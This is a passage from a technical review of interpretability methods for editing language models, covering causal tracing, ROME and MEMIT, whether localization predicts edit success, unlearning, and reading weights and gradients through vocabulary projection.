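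Kadu and colleagues calculate how much patching one component at a time can miss when components influence each other linearly. If the logit can be any polynomial of degree three or less in the components, single patches cannot detect 30% of the dimensions of the space of these polynomials for two components, and 71% for five. Real models were less extreme. Across 185 runs on GPT-2 Small and two Qwen models, single patches could detect every interaction of this kind at least slightly. But the interaction that was hardest to detect because of how the components were connected was usually more than ten times as detectable, in mean-square terms, when both components changed together as when only one was patched.

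Kadu and colleagues also tested directly whether a patching result still holds when another component changes. In the GPT-2 Small circuit that completes sentences about John and Mary, they changed an earlier head and measured again how much a later name-copying head affected the answer. The effect changed by a median of 2.6% of its typical size, and when they repeated the test on 24 new prompts, the change again met their criteria for being small. Single-head measurements were therefore reliable for this pair, but they call the result exploratory, and it covers one connection in a small and unusually well-studied circuit.

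### Which disagreements count against which method

When later layers already cancel or transform a component's output in the unmodified model, the disagreement counts against the readout. The cupboard was not why the early head in GELU-4L favored "bottom", and a better ablation method would not change that. The same applies to the early layers in Chinchilla that the answer depends on even though they contribute almost nothing to it directly. An editor should not choose or rule out these components by their token lists.

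If backup heads act only after someone removes a component, a small patching effect understates that component's part in producing the original answer, and the readout may describe that part better. But an editor wants to know how the changed model will behave, and the small effect predicts this better because backups will respond to a permanent change as well as a temporary one. The editor can change the backups too, as the experiments with groups of 50 heads suggest, or accept that the edit will achieve less than the readout would lead them to expect.

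A disagreement is a reason to discount the patch if the patch makes a change that the edit would not make. Setting a neuron's output to zero is weak evidence about an edit that only turns its output vector slightly, as is swapping one concept's direction on a single prompt when the edit applies to every text. Editors can avoid this mismatch more easily than researchers who want to explain the original model, because editors can test the exact change they intend to make. Adding $a_i(x)\,D$ to the residual stream wherever neuron $i$ fires, with the coefficient recomputed as the model runs, reproduces the edited model exactly. If this pushes later layers into unusual states, those states are part of the result, because the permanent edit will produce them too.

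## Whether locating information tells an editor where to write

An editor who can test a finished edit still has to decide which weights to change. Locating a fact in the model is little help in choosing the best layer to edit, even when the evidence comes from intervening on the model, which is stronger evidence than a vocabulary readout. ROME and MEMIT, two well-known editing methods, locate facts by intervention and then rewrite them there.

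### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing, a form of activation patching that looks for the place where a model recalls a fact. The model first reads a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researcher then adds random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", which usually makes the model lose the answer. Finally, the researcher keeps the noise but restores one internal vector $h$ to its value from the clean run. The indirect effect of $h$ on the answer $o$ is the probability that this recovers:

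$$\mathrm{IE}(h) = P(o \mid \text{noise},\ h\ \text{restored}) - P(o \mid \text{noise})$$

On 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the correct answer's probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. At the same token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP blocks in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject when the model processes the last token of its name, and that attention later carries those facts to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well.

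### How ROME and MEMIT write a new fact

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) changes one MLP layer. Let $k$ be the vector of that layer's activation coefficients on some text, and let $W$ be the matrix whose columns are the neurons' output vectors, so the layer's output is $Wk$. ROME treats $W$ as a memory that returns an output for each "key" $k$.

To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME needs a key for the subject and an output for the new answer. The key $k_*$ is the average of $k$ at the last token of "Space Needle" over a set of short random openings. Gradient descent then searches for an output $m_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the block's real output at that token. A penalty discourages changes to what the model says the Space Needle is. ROME then makes the smallest change to the memory, measured over ordinary text, that returns $m_*$ for $k_*$:

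$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{m_* - Wk_*}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}$$

The matrix $C$ records how the coefficients vary together on Wikipedia text. Every neuron's output vector moves along the same direction $\Lambda$, by an amount that depends on $C^{-1}k_*$. On another text with key $k$, the block's output therefore changes by

$$\frac{k_*^\top C^{-1} k}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}\,(m_* - Wk_*)$$

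Suppose a layer has three neurons, $C$ is the identity matrix and $k_* = (2, 1, 0)$. The edit does not affect a text with key $(0, 0, 3)$, but a text with key $(1, 1, 0)$ receives 60% of the change. The edit avoids changing other subjects only to the extent that their keys differ from the edited subject's key.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a collection of false facts for a model to adopt. In GPT-2 XL, the false answer became more probable than the true one on nearly every edited prompt and on 96.4% of paraphrases. For similar subjects whose answers should not change, the true answer was more probable in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before the edit.

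*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) describes MEMIT, which stores many facts at once and spreads each over several layers. Tracing pointed to layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J, an open 28-layer model. For each fact, MEMIT finds a residual-stream vector at layer 8 that produces the new answer. It then edits layer 3 to supply a sixth of the required change, recomputes the activations, edits layer 4 to supply a fifth of what remains, and continues until layer 8 supplies the rest. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains that ROME forces the memory to return the new output exactly, while MEMIT minimizes the squared error over the new and old associations together.

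The choice between MEMIT and ROME makes a large difference when there are many edits. After 10,000 edits with MEMIT, GPT-J gave the new answer on 96.7% of prompts and 89.7% of paraphrases. Its accuracy on unrelated facts was 26.6%, almost the same as the unedited model's 27.0%. After 10,000 successive edits with ROME, it gave the new answer on only 21.0% of prompts, and its accuracy on unrelated facts fell to 0.9%.

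In both methods, causal tracing supplies only the layers and the token position. Neither the optimization that finds the new vector nor the formula that changes the weights uses the tracing results. *CounterMoral* (2026), which uses ROME to edit moral judgments, skips tracing and edits the layer that a software toolkit sets by default. The optimization also runs the later layers on real prompts, so it accounts for effects that a plain vocabulary projection leaves out. ROME could therefore work well even if tracing had chosen a needlessly specific layer, or the wrong one.

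### Comparing tracing with edit success, fact by fact

Meng and colleagues checked whether the traced location was a good place to edit. Edits in GPT-2 XL generalized best at layer 18, near the peak of the tracing effects, but both measurements were averages over many facts. Suppose tracing places one fact at layer 3 and another at layer 15, while both are easiest to edit at layer 9. Both averages would be layer 9, even though tracing would have given the wrong layer for each fact.

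In 2023, Hase, Bansal and colleagues made the comparison for individual facts in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* They took 652 CounterFact prompts that GPT-J completed correctly. For each fact and layer, they restored the MLP outputs of five neighboring layers and measured how much of the lost probability came back:

$$\text{tracing effect} = \frac{P(o \mid \text{noise, restored}) - P(o \mid \text{noise})}{P(o \mid \text{clean}) - P(o \mid \text{noise})}$$

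If the probability of "Seattle" is 0.923 on the clean prompt, 0.001 with noise and 0.5 after restoration, the tracing effect is about 0.54, the share of the lost probability that restoration recovers. The reported effect is the largest value over all token positions. For many facts, it peaked outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT normally edit, for instance in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

They then inserted a false answer with ROME at nine different layers, one at a time, and measured success as a share of the largest possible increase in that answer's probability:

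$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{P_{\text{edited}}(o_{\text{false}}) - P(o_{\text{false}})}{1 - P(o_{\text{false}})}$$

At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, facts with larger tracing effects were slightly harder to rewrite (correlation −0.13). At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. In a regression over all edits, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

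Those figures partly reflect how little the scores varied. ROME averaged above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so the layer variable may mostly separate the last layer from the rest. Scores on paraphrased prompts are a better test of tracing, because the layer explained only 27.9% of their variance and left much more to explain. Tracing still added only 2.4 percentage points.

### Editing problems closer to what tracing measures

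Inserting a false fact is a different task from restoring a true one, so Hase and colleagues tried four other kinds of edit. They also used MEMIT and two versions of fine-tuning, which changed either one layer or five. The table shows, for each problem, the method with which tracing improved the prediction of rewrite scores most. The figures are percentages of variance explained:

| Goal of the edit | Method | Layer alone | Layer and tracing |
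|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a false answer | Fine-tuning, one layer | 75.6 | 75.8 |
| Produce the answer the model gives under noise | ROME | 29.4 | 31.0 |
| Erase the true answer | Fine-tuning, one layer | 64.3 | 64.6 |
| Strengthen the true answer | Fine-tuning, five layers | 42.4 | 43.6 |
| Produce the true answer despite noise in the subject | Fine-tuning, five layers | 63.4 | 66.6 |

Tracing helped most in the last problem, which Hase and colleagues call Fact Forcing. Fact Forcing uses the same noisy input as causal tracing and also aims to recover the true answer. The 3.2-point gain was statistically significant, but an editor would still have done better to ignore tracing and always choose an early-to-middle layer. Fact Forcing also has little practical use. Erasure is closer to what people want when they remove private or dangerous information, and tracing added at most 0.3 points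 there.

The result also held for GPT-2 XL, for another set of facts and for a localization method that sets activations to zero. It also held for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, so the predictions aren't poor only because most facts are spread across the network. But the tests used short English prompts about simple facts, and neither model has more than about 6 billion parameters.

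Tracing did help somewhat at a coarser level. It drew attention to MLP blocks and to the last token of the subject's name, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens. But it did not identify the best layer to edit for a particular fact.

### Why an edit can succeed where the fact is not stored

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that other layers supply. Suppose layers 16 to 20 add 6 to the logit of "Seattle". ROME, editing layer 6, searches for a layer-6 output that leads the model to answer "Paris" once the later layers have run. It might find one that adds 10 to the logit of "Paris". The model then answers "Paris", although layers 16 to 20 still add 6 to "Seattle". An edit after layer 20 could also outweigh their contribution.

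An early edit could also change what the later layers retrieve. If they receive a representation that resembles that of a Paris landmark, they may stop contributing "Seattle". Both routes change the answer without changing the weights that originally supplied it. *The Anatomy of an Edit*, which compares successful and failed edits, reports that attention in the middle and late layers does most to promote the new answer. We would expect this if later components carry an edit's effect to the output.

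Hase and colleagues did not test the override hypothesis. They find it puzzling because rearranging a transformer's layers badly damages the model, which suggests that it matters where information enters. ROME may avoid this problem because it finds a new output vector for whichever layer it edits, suited to the layers that follow, whereas rearranging moves existing layers without adjusting them.

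An override may be good enough for correcting an outdated fact. It is riskier for deleting a secret, because the original information may still be in the weights, and a different prompt or further training could bring it back.

### Does a successful edit confirm the location?

Researchers often validate a claim that a behavior is localized in one part of a model by editing that part and checking that the behavior changes. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, examined a case where this evidence looked very strong. An earlier method for making models more truthful trained probes on all 1,024 attention heads of a 7-billion-parameter model and selected the 16 heads whose outputs best distinguished true answers from false ones. It then edited the output of each of those 16 heads by adding a vector that pointed from false answers toward true ones.

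Wang and Veitch repeated this on Alpaca-7B with TruthfulQA. They scored the model's answers for truthfulness and informativeness, so it could not score well by refusing to answer. Editing the 16 selected heads worked far better than editing 16 random ones, which often had no noticeable effect. This would normally count as good evidence that the selected heads encode truthfulness.

But the same activations determined both which heads to edit and what to add to them. A head that the probes rated poorly also received a noisy, badly chosen vector. Wang and Veitch therefore trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads, using pairs of true and false answers. The edit to a layer had the form

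$$\langle a, o\rangle \sum_{h \in H} W_h b_h$$

where $H$ is the set of heads to edit, $b_h$ is the learned change to head $h$'s output, and $W_h$ carries that change into the residual stream. The vector $a$ sets the strength of the edit according to $o$, the combined output of all the heads in the layer.

With these trained edits, the selected heads performed about as well as fine-tuning across all heads, but so did many of the random sets. Wang and Veitch then tried 24 random heads one at a time. Five of them matched the full fine-tuning, and none of the five had high probe accuracy. If that rate held across the model, more than 200 heads would each be enough on their own to match it. The selected heads kept only a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, which measure the probability the model gives to fixed answers rather than what it writes.

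In the single-head experiment, $a$ reads every head in the layer, so an edit that writes through one head can still use information from the others. The experiment shows that many heads are good places to write a correction, but it does not show where the model represents truthfulness. It also covers only one model and one broad behavior.

The same problem can affect edits based on vocabulary readouts. An editor may use a token list to choose a neuron, then use the same tokens to construct the change $D$. If the editor builds changes for random neurons the same way, those edits may fail because the method suits those neurons poorly. A fair comparison would optimize the change separately for the random neurons.

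### Finding memorized text

No one knows where facts and truthfulness are located in a model, so it is hard to check a localization method. *LACUNA* (2026) points out that treating one method's output as the correct answer would be circular, because the test would measure only whether two methods agree. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, solved this by creating the location themselves. They chose a small random set of neurons and trained only those neurons' output vectors to memorize a sentence about something new, such as a coronavirus variant that emerged after the model's training data ended. They then counted how many of the chosen neurons each method found.

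A second test used text that models had memorized during ordinary training and disabled the neurons that each method identified. The five methods ranked the same on both tests. Disabling the 0.5% of neurons in Pythia-6.9B that the best method identified made the model forget an average of 57.7% of the target tokens. Localization methods can therefore find neurons that matter for a memorized passage.

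However, with all five methods it was hard to erase one passage without damaging others, because the neurons they found also helped to reproduce other memorized text. An editor could therefore locate a passage correctly and still damage other passages by deleting it there. The test with planted sentences avoids some of this difficulty because it forces each sentence into a few weights, while ordinary training may spread a passage more widely.

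*Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) gives further evidence that shared representations matter. Unlearning means removing knowledge or an ability from a trained model. The study varied the model while keeping the data and the three unlearning methods fixed. With all three methods, models with more separate representations lost less of the knowledge and abilities they were supposed to keep.

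### Edits aimed at fact lookup

The best evidence for localization comes from *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024), which argues that a location's usefulness depends on how it is found. Causal tracing and attribution patching (a faster approximation of activation patching) rank components by their effect on the output. Guo and colleagues instead looked for the MLP layers that retrieve a fact and add it to the model's representation of the subject, before later components turn it into an answer.

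They studied Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama 3 8B on facts about which sport an athlete plays. To find the layers that look up these facts, they trained a probe on each layer to identify the sport and chose the range where the probes' accuracy rose quickly, roughly layers 2 to 8. For CounterFact, where the answers don't fall into a few categories, they identified the components that write the answer directly to the output, then selected the MLP layers that most influence those components.

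In one experiment, they fine-tuned different parts of a model to forget every basketball player's sport. The table gives accuracy in percent. For the basketball players, lower is better:

| Trained components | Basketball players, original prompt | Basketball players, multiple choice | Other athletes | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching's choice | 0.0 | 76.7 | 100.0 | 60.2 |
| Causal tracing's choice | 20.1 | 84.9 | 99.8 | 61.1 |
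| Fact-lookup layers | 0.2 | 11.0 | 99.5 | 61.3 |
| Random components | 95.2 | 82.2 | 98.0 | 61.2 |
| All MLP layers | 0.0 | 27.9 | 99.4 | 60.6 |
| Whole model | 0.0 | 19.6 | 98.5 | 59.5 |

Training the components that attribution patching selected stopped the model from ever giving the right sport on the original prompt, but the model still chose it in 76.7% of multiple-choice questions. Training the fact-lookup layers instead reduced this to 11.0%. Training the whole model reduced it to 19.6%, so much of the improvement did not require localization. The random components are a weak control because training them barely worked even on the original prompt. Guo and colleagues tuned the training settings separately for causal tracing, the fact-lookup layers and the whole model, but reused causal tracing's settings for the random components.

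Localization had a clearer advantage when the edits assigned new sports to a small group of athletes. On multiple-choice questions, models edited at the fact-lookup layers chose the new sport over 40 percentage points more often than models edited at the layers identified by causal tracing or throughout the network. After edits located by output effects, probes on the early layers could still identify the original sport almost perfectly, which suggests that these edits changed the answer but left the underlying information in place.

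Guo and colleagues then retrained the edited models on half of the athletes' true sports and tested them on the other half. Retraining recovered as much as 63% of the forgotten information when causal tracing had chosen the components to edit, compared with about 20% when the edits targeted the fact-lookup layers. But they report in an appendix that editing random components, all MLP layers or the whole model was competitive with editing the fact-lookup layers. The result is therefore stronger evidence against using causal tracing to choose components than for targeting fact lookup. On CounterFact, no edited model relearned more than 7%, which is too little to separate the methods.

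These findings are compatible with those of Hase and colleagues, who tested whether each fact's tracing result predicts the best layer for editing that fact. Guo and colleagues chose one group of layers for a whole set of facts and judged edits by how well they survived new formats and retraining. Both studies support editing early-to-middle MLP layers, and neither found that choosing components by their effect on the output worked well.

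Guo and colleagues attribute the fragile edits to components that contribute directly to the answer's logit. A vocabulary readout also favors such components, and it may miss the lookup layers if their output points toward "basketball" only after later processing. If so, someone who chooses components by their token lists would tend to make the edits that a change of format most easily undoes. This is an inference from what vocabulary readouts measure, since Guo and colleagues did not test them.

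### Later evidence from unlearning

Studies from 2025 and 2026 have not settled the question. *LACUNA* cites a 2025 result that unlearning success is not causally related to targeting the parameters that localization methods select. This extends the finding of Hase and colleagues from rewriting facts to removing them. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) tries to explain why other unlearning studies nevertheless report that localization works much better than choosing parameters at random. It finds that the components responsible for skills, which depend heavily on attention, change considerably during training, so localization results obtained before the edit are soon out of date. Factual knowledge depends more on MLP layers, whose role stays more stable, so localization may remain useful there for longer.

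*Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) treats localization as one input in choosing which parameters to update, and considers whether that choice should change as unlearning proceeds. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) instead describes a way to confine selected knowledge to chosen parameters during pretraining. After that knowledge was removed, restoring it took seven times as many fine-tuning steps as it did with RMU, a method that unlearns by fine-tuning a finished model. Editors of existing models have to work with whatever arrangement training produced.

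### What this means for edits based on readouts

Even causal tracing is a poor predictor of the best layer to edit, so finding that a neuron's top tokens name a fact is not enough reason to edit that neuron. In Billa's steering experiments, the logit lens often identified a good layer, so a readout could in principle predict edit success better than tracing does. But showing this for weight edits would require a comparison like that of Hase and colleagues, made fact by fact and controlling for layer.

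A successful edit doesn't establish that the readout was right. Suppose a well-optimized edit works 95% of the time at a neuron responsible for the behavior and 90% of the time at one that is not. An editor who gave the readout a 50% chance of being right should raise that to only about 51% after a success. Success is more informative if edits elsewhere usually fail, which an editor can check by optimizing equally large edits at randomly chosen neurons in the same layer and in others. If edits at the neuron chosen by the readout do no better in tests of rephrased prompts, neighboring facts and retraining, the success came from the optimization, not from the choice of neuron.

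## Reading weights directly, and the first edits made from such readings

Vocabulary projection also works on weights that share the residual stream's coordinates, so researchers can read the parameters they might edit. By 2022, they were using these readings to choose interventions, but few of the early experiments tested whether the readings were right.

### Output vectors of MLP neurons

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, turned each neuron's output vector into a distribution over the vocabulary:

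$$p_i = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U v_i)$$

The researchers studied a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles, with 4,096 neurons per layer. To check the readings, they found the training text that gave each neuron its highest coefficient, then compared the next word in that text with the top token of the neuron's output vector. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10. From layer 11 the match rate rose, reaching 3.5%. That is far above the 0.0004% expected from random guessing, but even in the best layers more than 96% of neurons did not match. The researchers suggest that the lower layers may use different coordinates.

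A vector might promote a general theme without ranking the exact next word first. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, therefore had graduate students in language processing look for themes shared by at least four of each vector's top 30 tokens. The students read ten randomly chosen output vectors per layer from the Wikipedia model and from the 12-layer GPT-2. For comparison, they also read random vectors with the same mean and spread, and the complete outputs of MLP blocks. The table shows the percentage of top tokens that belonged to a theme. For the output vectors and complete outputs, it excludes themes of function words or punctuation.

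| What the students read | Wikipedia model | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Output vectors of single neurons | 55.1 | 36.7 |
| Random vectors | 22.7 | 16.0 |
| Complete MLP outputs | 19.7 | 11.8 |

These are shares of tokens, so they don't measure how many vectors are interpretable. Across layers, the share for output vectors ranged from 40% to 70% in the Wikipedia model and from 20% to 65% in GPT-2. The researchers think the students missed some themes because many tokens were rare words or fragments. But the students also found themes in random vectors, so a list with a few related words is weak evidence about a neuron.

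The last row matters to editors because the MLP block adds its complete output to the residual stream. In the Wikipedia model, the top token of a layer's output matched none of its neurons' top tokens on at least 68% of texts, so one neuron's list is a poor guide to what its layer promotes.

### Attention and MLP matrices

Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, extended the projection to all of a transformer's weight matrices. An attention head uses two matrices, $W_Q$ and $W_K$, to decide where to attend, and two more, $W_V$ and $W_O$, to transform what it finds there. Each pair multiplies out to a single matrix, which gives a score for every pair of tokens $s$ and $t$:

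$$u_s^\top W_Q W_K^\top u_t \qquad\text{and}\qquad u_s^\top W_V W_O\, u_t$$

The first score estimates how strongly a position holding $s$ attends to one holding $t$, and the second estimates how much the head promotes $t$ after attending to $s$. Using the same vectors for input and output tokens is reasonable in GPT-2, which has one matrix for both. The inner product of $u_t$ with an MLP neuron's input weights estimates how strongly token $t$ activates the neuron.

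These formulas are approximations. Ignoring normalization and bias terms, they can be made exact by using an inverse of the embedding matrix, but the top tokens then represent the original vector poorly. Dar and colleagues replaced the inverse with the matrix's transpose because people can read only the top of a list of 50,000 tokens.

The paper does not report what share of the matrices is interpretable. It presents a few of GPT-2 medium's 384 attention heads, chosen by hand, and their top token pairs reflect relations such as gender, geography and parts of words. Its example MLP neurons were drawn at random from the roughly 5% whose input and output lists shared at least 15% of their top 100 tokens.

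In an experiment that bears more directly on editing, they fine-tuned the top three layers of a 12-layer GPT-2 to classify movie reviews, then projected the changes in its weights. Words such as "masterpiece" and "incompetence" often appeared in the changes to the MLP input weights and to $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$. They did not appear in the changes to $W_O$ or to the neurons' output vectors, which write to the residual stream. The model had therefore learned a new task with no readable change in the vectors that editors most often project.

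Dar and colleagues also tested whether different models share the vocabulary as a common space. They took GPT-2 medium's internal vectors, used both models' embedding matrices to convert them into the coordinates of a smaller, fine-tuned model, and passed them to that model's top layers. With 3 of 11 random seeds, the combined model reached about 70% accuracy on movie reviews, where guessing gives 50%. The other seeds did no better than guessing, so the projection preserved useful information only sometimes.

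### Singular vectors

In 2022, Beren Millidge and Sid Black of the research company Conjecture found most single neurons in GPT-2 hard to read and tried a different unit. Singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a sum of simple parts:

$$M = \sum_i \sigma_i\, a_i b_i^\top$$

Each part measures how much of the input lies along $b_i$, multiplies the result by the singular value $\sigma_i$, and writes it along $a_i$. The parts with the largest singular values affect the output most. We can use $W_U$ to project whichever of the two vectors is in the residual stream's coordinates. In one attention head of GPT-2 medium, the top tokens of successive vectors were about writing, recordings, newspapers and social media.

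Millidge and Black themselves labeled the first 40 singular vectors of each layer's MLP input matrix, 960 in all. They accepted a vector as interpretable if roughly 70% to 80% of its tokens fit one theme. By this standard, the share of interpretable vectors rose almost steadily with depth, and they estimated it at about 70% to 80% of the top 50 vectors in the later layers. The tokens for the first vector in a matrix were usually only very common or very rare words.

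Millidge and Black then had GPT-3 label the first 30 vectors of the MLP matrices in three sizes of GPT-2. The share of interpretable vectors rose from about 40–50% in early layers to 80–90% in late ones. They warn that GPT-3 tended to invent themes, and that a second prompt to check its answers only partly corrected this. In their hand labeling, vectors became less interpretable further down the ranking of singular values, but GPT-3's labels showed no such decline. They saw no themes in random matrices, but give no count of labeled vectors for this comparison.

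Singular vectors are also not unique. Reversing the signs of both $a_i$ and $b_i$ leaves the matrix unchanged, so which end of the token list counts as the top is arbitrary. When two singular values are equal, rotating their vectors into each other changes both token lists but not the matrix. Millidge and Black considered the values in their attention example far enough apart to avoid this second problem.

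Later work has kept the decomposition and tried to supply the missing evidence about how models use the vectors it produces. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* pairs each vector that detects an input with the vector written in response, and measures how much each pair directly contributes to the predictions of GPT-2 models. Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, applies the decomposition to the unembedding matrix. In Gemma-2-2B, the most tightly clustered tokens use the long "s" of old English printing.

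Miyashita proposes such readings as a safety check before a model's release, and reports offensive vocabulary clusters in Qwen2.5-1.5B that remained after instruction tuning. But a cluster in the unembedding matrix means its tokens have similar vectors. Earlier layers may seldom produce a residual stream that points toward them. In Gemma-2-2B, the matrix's structure was nearly identical before and after instruction tuning, so the reading did not detect whatever the tuning had changed.

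### What a weight reading leaves out

Two neurons could have identical output vectors even if one fired at every comma and the other once in a million words. Their token lists would be the same, but rewriting the first would affect far more text. In the Wikipedia model, 10% to 50% of a layer's neurons were active on a typical text.

The token list also leaves out the coefficient's sign, which matters even in models without gated neurons. In GPT-2, Geva and colleagues found that neurons with negative coefficients were sometimes among the ten largest contributors to a layer's output.

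Reading a gated neuron's input weights together with its output vector can recover some of this information. Gerstner and Schütze describe "depletion neurons", which remove the direction of their own gate vector from the residual stream. If that direction represents "press", the neuron responds to "press" and reduces it. Deleting the neuron would strengthen "press", but an editor who looked only at the top of the neuron's output list might never see the word.

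A neuron may also have several roles. Graduate students examined the 25 texts that most activated each of 160 neurons in the Wikipedia model and found an average of 3.6 patterns per neuron. A list of 30 tokens covers less than a thousandth of GPT-2's vocabulary, but zeroing the output vector removes the neuron's contribution to every token in every context where it fires. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) makes the case for neurons as units of analysis, though a neuron that people can interpret may still have more than one role.

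### Turning up non-toxic vectors

An intervention tests a reading if the reading predicts a result that a comparable intervention would not produce. Geva and colleagues came close to such a test in 2022. They had found that MLP layers make a token the top prediction mainly by promoting it rather than by suppressing its competitors, so they tried to make GPT-2 less toxic by strengthening vectors with harmless themes.

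In under five minutes, they picked ten output vectors by hand whose top tokens included words such as "safe", "thank" and "peaceful". They set these neurons' coefficients to 3 while the model wrote 20-token continuations of 1,225 prompts that tend to elicit toxic text. Perspective API, an automated toxicity scorer, judged the results. A second set of ten came from vectors whose top tokens the same scorer had rated as clearly non-toxic. The researchers also tried an existing method, self-debiasing, which lowers the probability of words that the model itself associates with toxic text, and a filter that blocks banned words:

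| Intervention | Toxic continuations (%) | Threats (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5 | 16.4 | 21.7 |
| Ten hand-picked vectors | 30.8 | 6.0 | 25.3 |
| Ten vectors chosen by toxicity score | 52.7 | 13.3 | 23.8 |
| Self-debiasing | 37.2 | 7.8 | 23.9 |
| Word filter | 46.9 | 16.3 | not reported |

The hand-picked vectors nearly halved the toxicity rate but raised perplexity by 17%. The vectors chosen by score, which are the closest thing to a control, reduced toxicity by only 5.8 percentage points, yet raised perplexity more than half as much as the hand-picked ones did. General disruption of the model is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, and the themes in the hand-picked lists did predict something about the vectors. A group of vectors chosen without regard to their tokens would have been a stronger control, but the researchers did not include one.

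The experiment tested the effect of adding the vectors. It did not test whether these neurons normally keep GPT-2's output polite, because fixing a coefficient at 3 overrides the neuron's usual activation. The intervention changed activations rather than weights, but it has an exact equivalent in the weights because each MLP block in GPT-2 also adds a constant bias vector. An editor could add $3v_i$ to the bias for each chosen $v_i$, then set that $v_i$ to zero. The model would then add the same vectors at every position of every text, including text with no risk of toxicity. The researchers measured perplexity but did not test performance on other tasks.

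### Removing singular vectors

Millidge and Black did change weights. To delete one part of a matrix, they subtracted it:

$$\hat M = M - \sigma_i\, a_i b_i^\top$$

They first removed a vector about writing from an attention head in layer 22 of GPT-2 medium, then decomposed the matrix again and found the other themes still in place. This result only illustrates the method, because the parts of a decomposition are orthogonal and subtracting one leaves the rest intact in any matrix, whether or not the token lists mean anything.

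Their other experiment was a small but real test. They gave the model a prompt that strongly suggested "fire" and removed the head's singular vectors one at a time. Removing the vector whose tokens were about fire lowered the log-probability of "fire" much more than removing the others did, while removing a vector about ice raised it. So one could have predicted from the token lists which deletion would matter most and that deleting the ice vector would have the opposite effect.

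The comparison with other vectors in the same head shows that the edit was selective for one word on one prompt. Millidge and Black report no perplexity after the edit and no results for rephrased or unrelated prompts, so its wider side effects are unknown. The head was also close to the output, where a vocabulary projection is most reliable. Even there, they report that removing one vector rarely changed the model's overall behavior, because many layers do similar work.

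They also built a tool that searches for singular vectors matching a list of words, which showed that a token list leaves out much of the vector it describes. When they converted a singular vector's own top tokens back into a vector, its cosine similarity with the original was only about 0.5, so only about a quarter of its squared length lay along the original direction. An edit built from the words in a list may therefore differ considerably from the vector that produced the list.

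### Reading gradients

*Backward Lens* applies the projection to the gradients that training uses to update weights. Suppose someone trains a model to give a new answer to a prompt, with one step of gradient descent and a learning rate $\eta$. If one ignores normalization and later layers, the change to the output vector of neuron $i$ at the last position of the prompt is

$$D_i = \eta\, a_i(x)\Big(u_{\text{new}} - \sum_t p_t\, u_t\Big)$$

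where $p_t$ is the probability that the model gave to token $t$ before the update. If the model gave the old answer a probability of 0.9, the bracket is roughly $u_{\text{new}} - 0.9\,u_{\text{old}}$. The update adds the new answer's unembedding vector and subtracts most of the old one's. At earlier layers, the residual stream carries the same signal back, along with other terms from the layers in between.

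The researchers checked this on GPT-2 models and Llama 2 7B with 100 prompts from CounterFact, the collection of false facts used to test ROME. In one case, they trained Llama 2 to complete "Lionel Messi plays for" with "Paris" instead of "Barcelona". The error signal at the last word ranked "Barcelona" at the top in many layers and "Paris" near the bottom. Gradient descent subtracts this signal, so the update promotes "Paris" and suppresses "Barcelona". Across the prompts, the new answer was among the lowest-ranked tokens in most layers, though less clearly in the first few.

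The old answer's rank was less extreme, as would be expected from the formula when that answer's probability is well below 1. In about 84% of cases, the models had not originally predicted the correct fact, and their top prediction was usually a word such as "a" or "the". In those cases, the subtraction applies mainly to function words and does little to weaken the original fact.

Very small gradients produced misleading token lists, with the same top and bottom tokens as a vector of zeros, including fragments such as "VIDIA". Rescaling each vector before projecting it removed many of these tokens. Anyone reading a weight change should therefore check its size before interpreting its tokens.

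### An edit that needs no gradient

If the main part of the update is the new answer's unembedding vector, one could write that vector directly and skip the backward pass. The researchers ran the model once on the prompt, recorded the coefficients in one MLP layer, and changed every output vector in that layer:

$$v_i \leftarrow v_i + \eta\, a_i(x)\, u_{\text{new}}$$

On the same prompt, neuron $i$ now adds an extra $\eta\, a_i(x)^2\, u_{\text{new}}$. The square is never negative, so the edit pushes toward the new answer whatever the sign of the coefficient. On another text $y$, the layer's output changes by

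$$\eta\,\Big(\sum_i a_i(x)\,a_i(y)\Big)\,u_{\text{new}}$$

The edit therefore spreads to any text that activates similar neurons. ROME limits this spread by giving less weight to patterns of coefficients that are common in ordinary text. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and texts produce the coefficients $(3, 1)$ and $(3, -1)$ equally often. The first neuron's coefficient is always 3, so only the second neuron distinguishes the texts. After an edit made on $(3, 1)$, a text with $(3, -1)$ receives $(9-1)/(9+1)$, or 80%, of the change without ROME's correction, and none with it.

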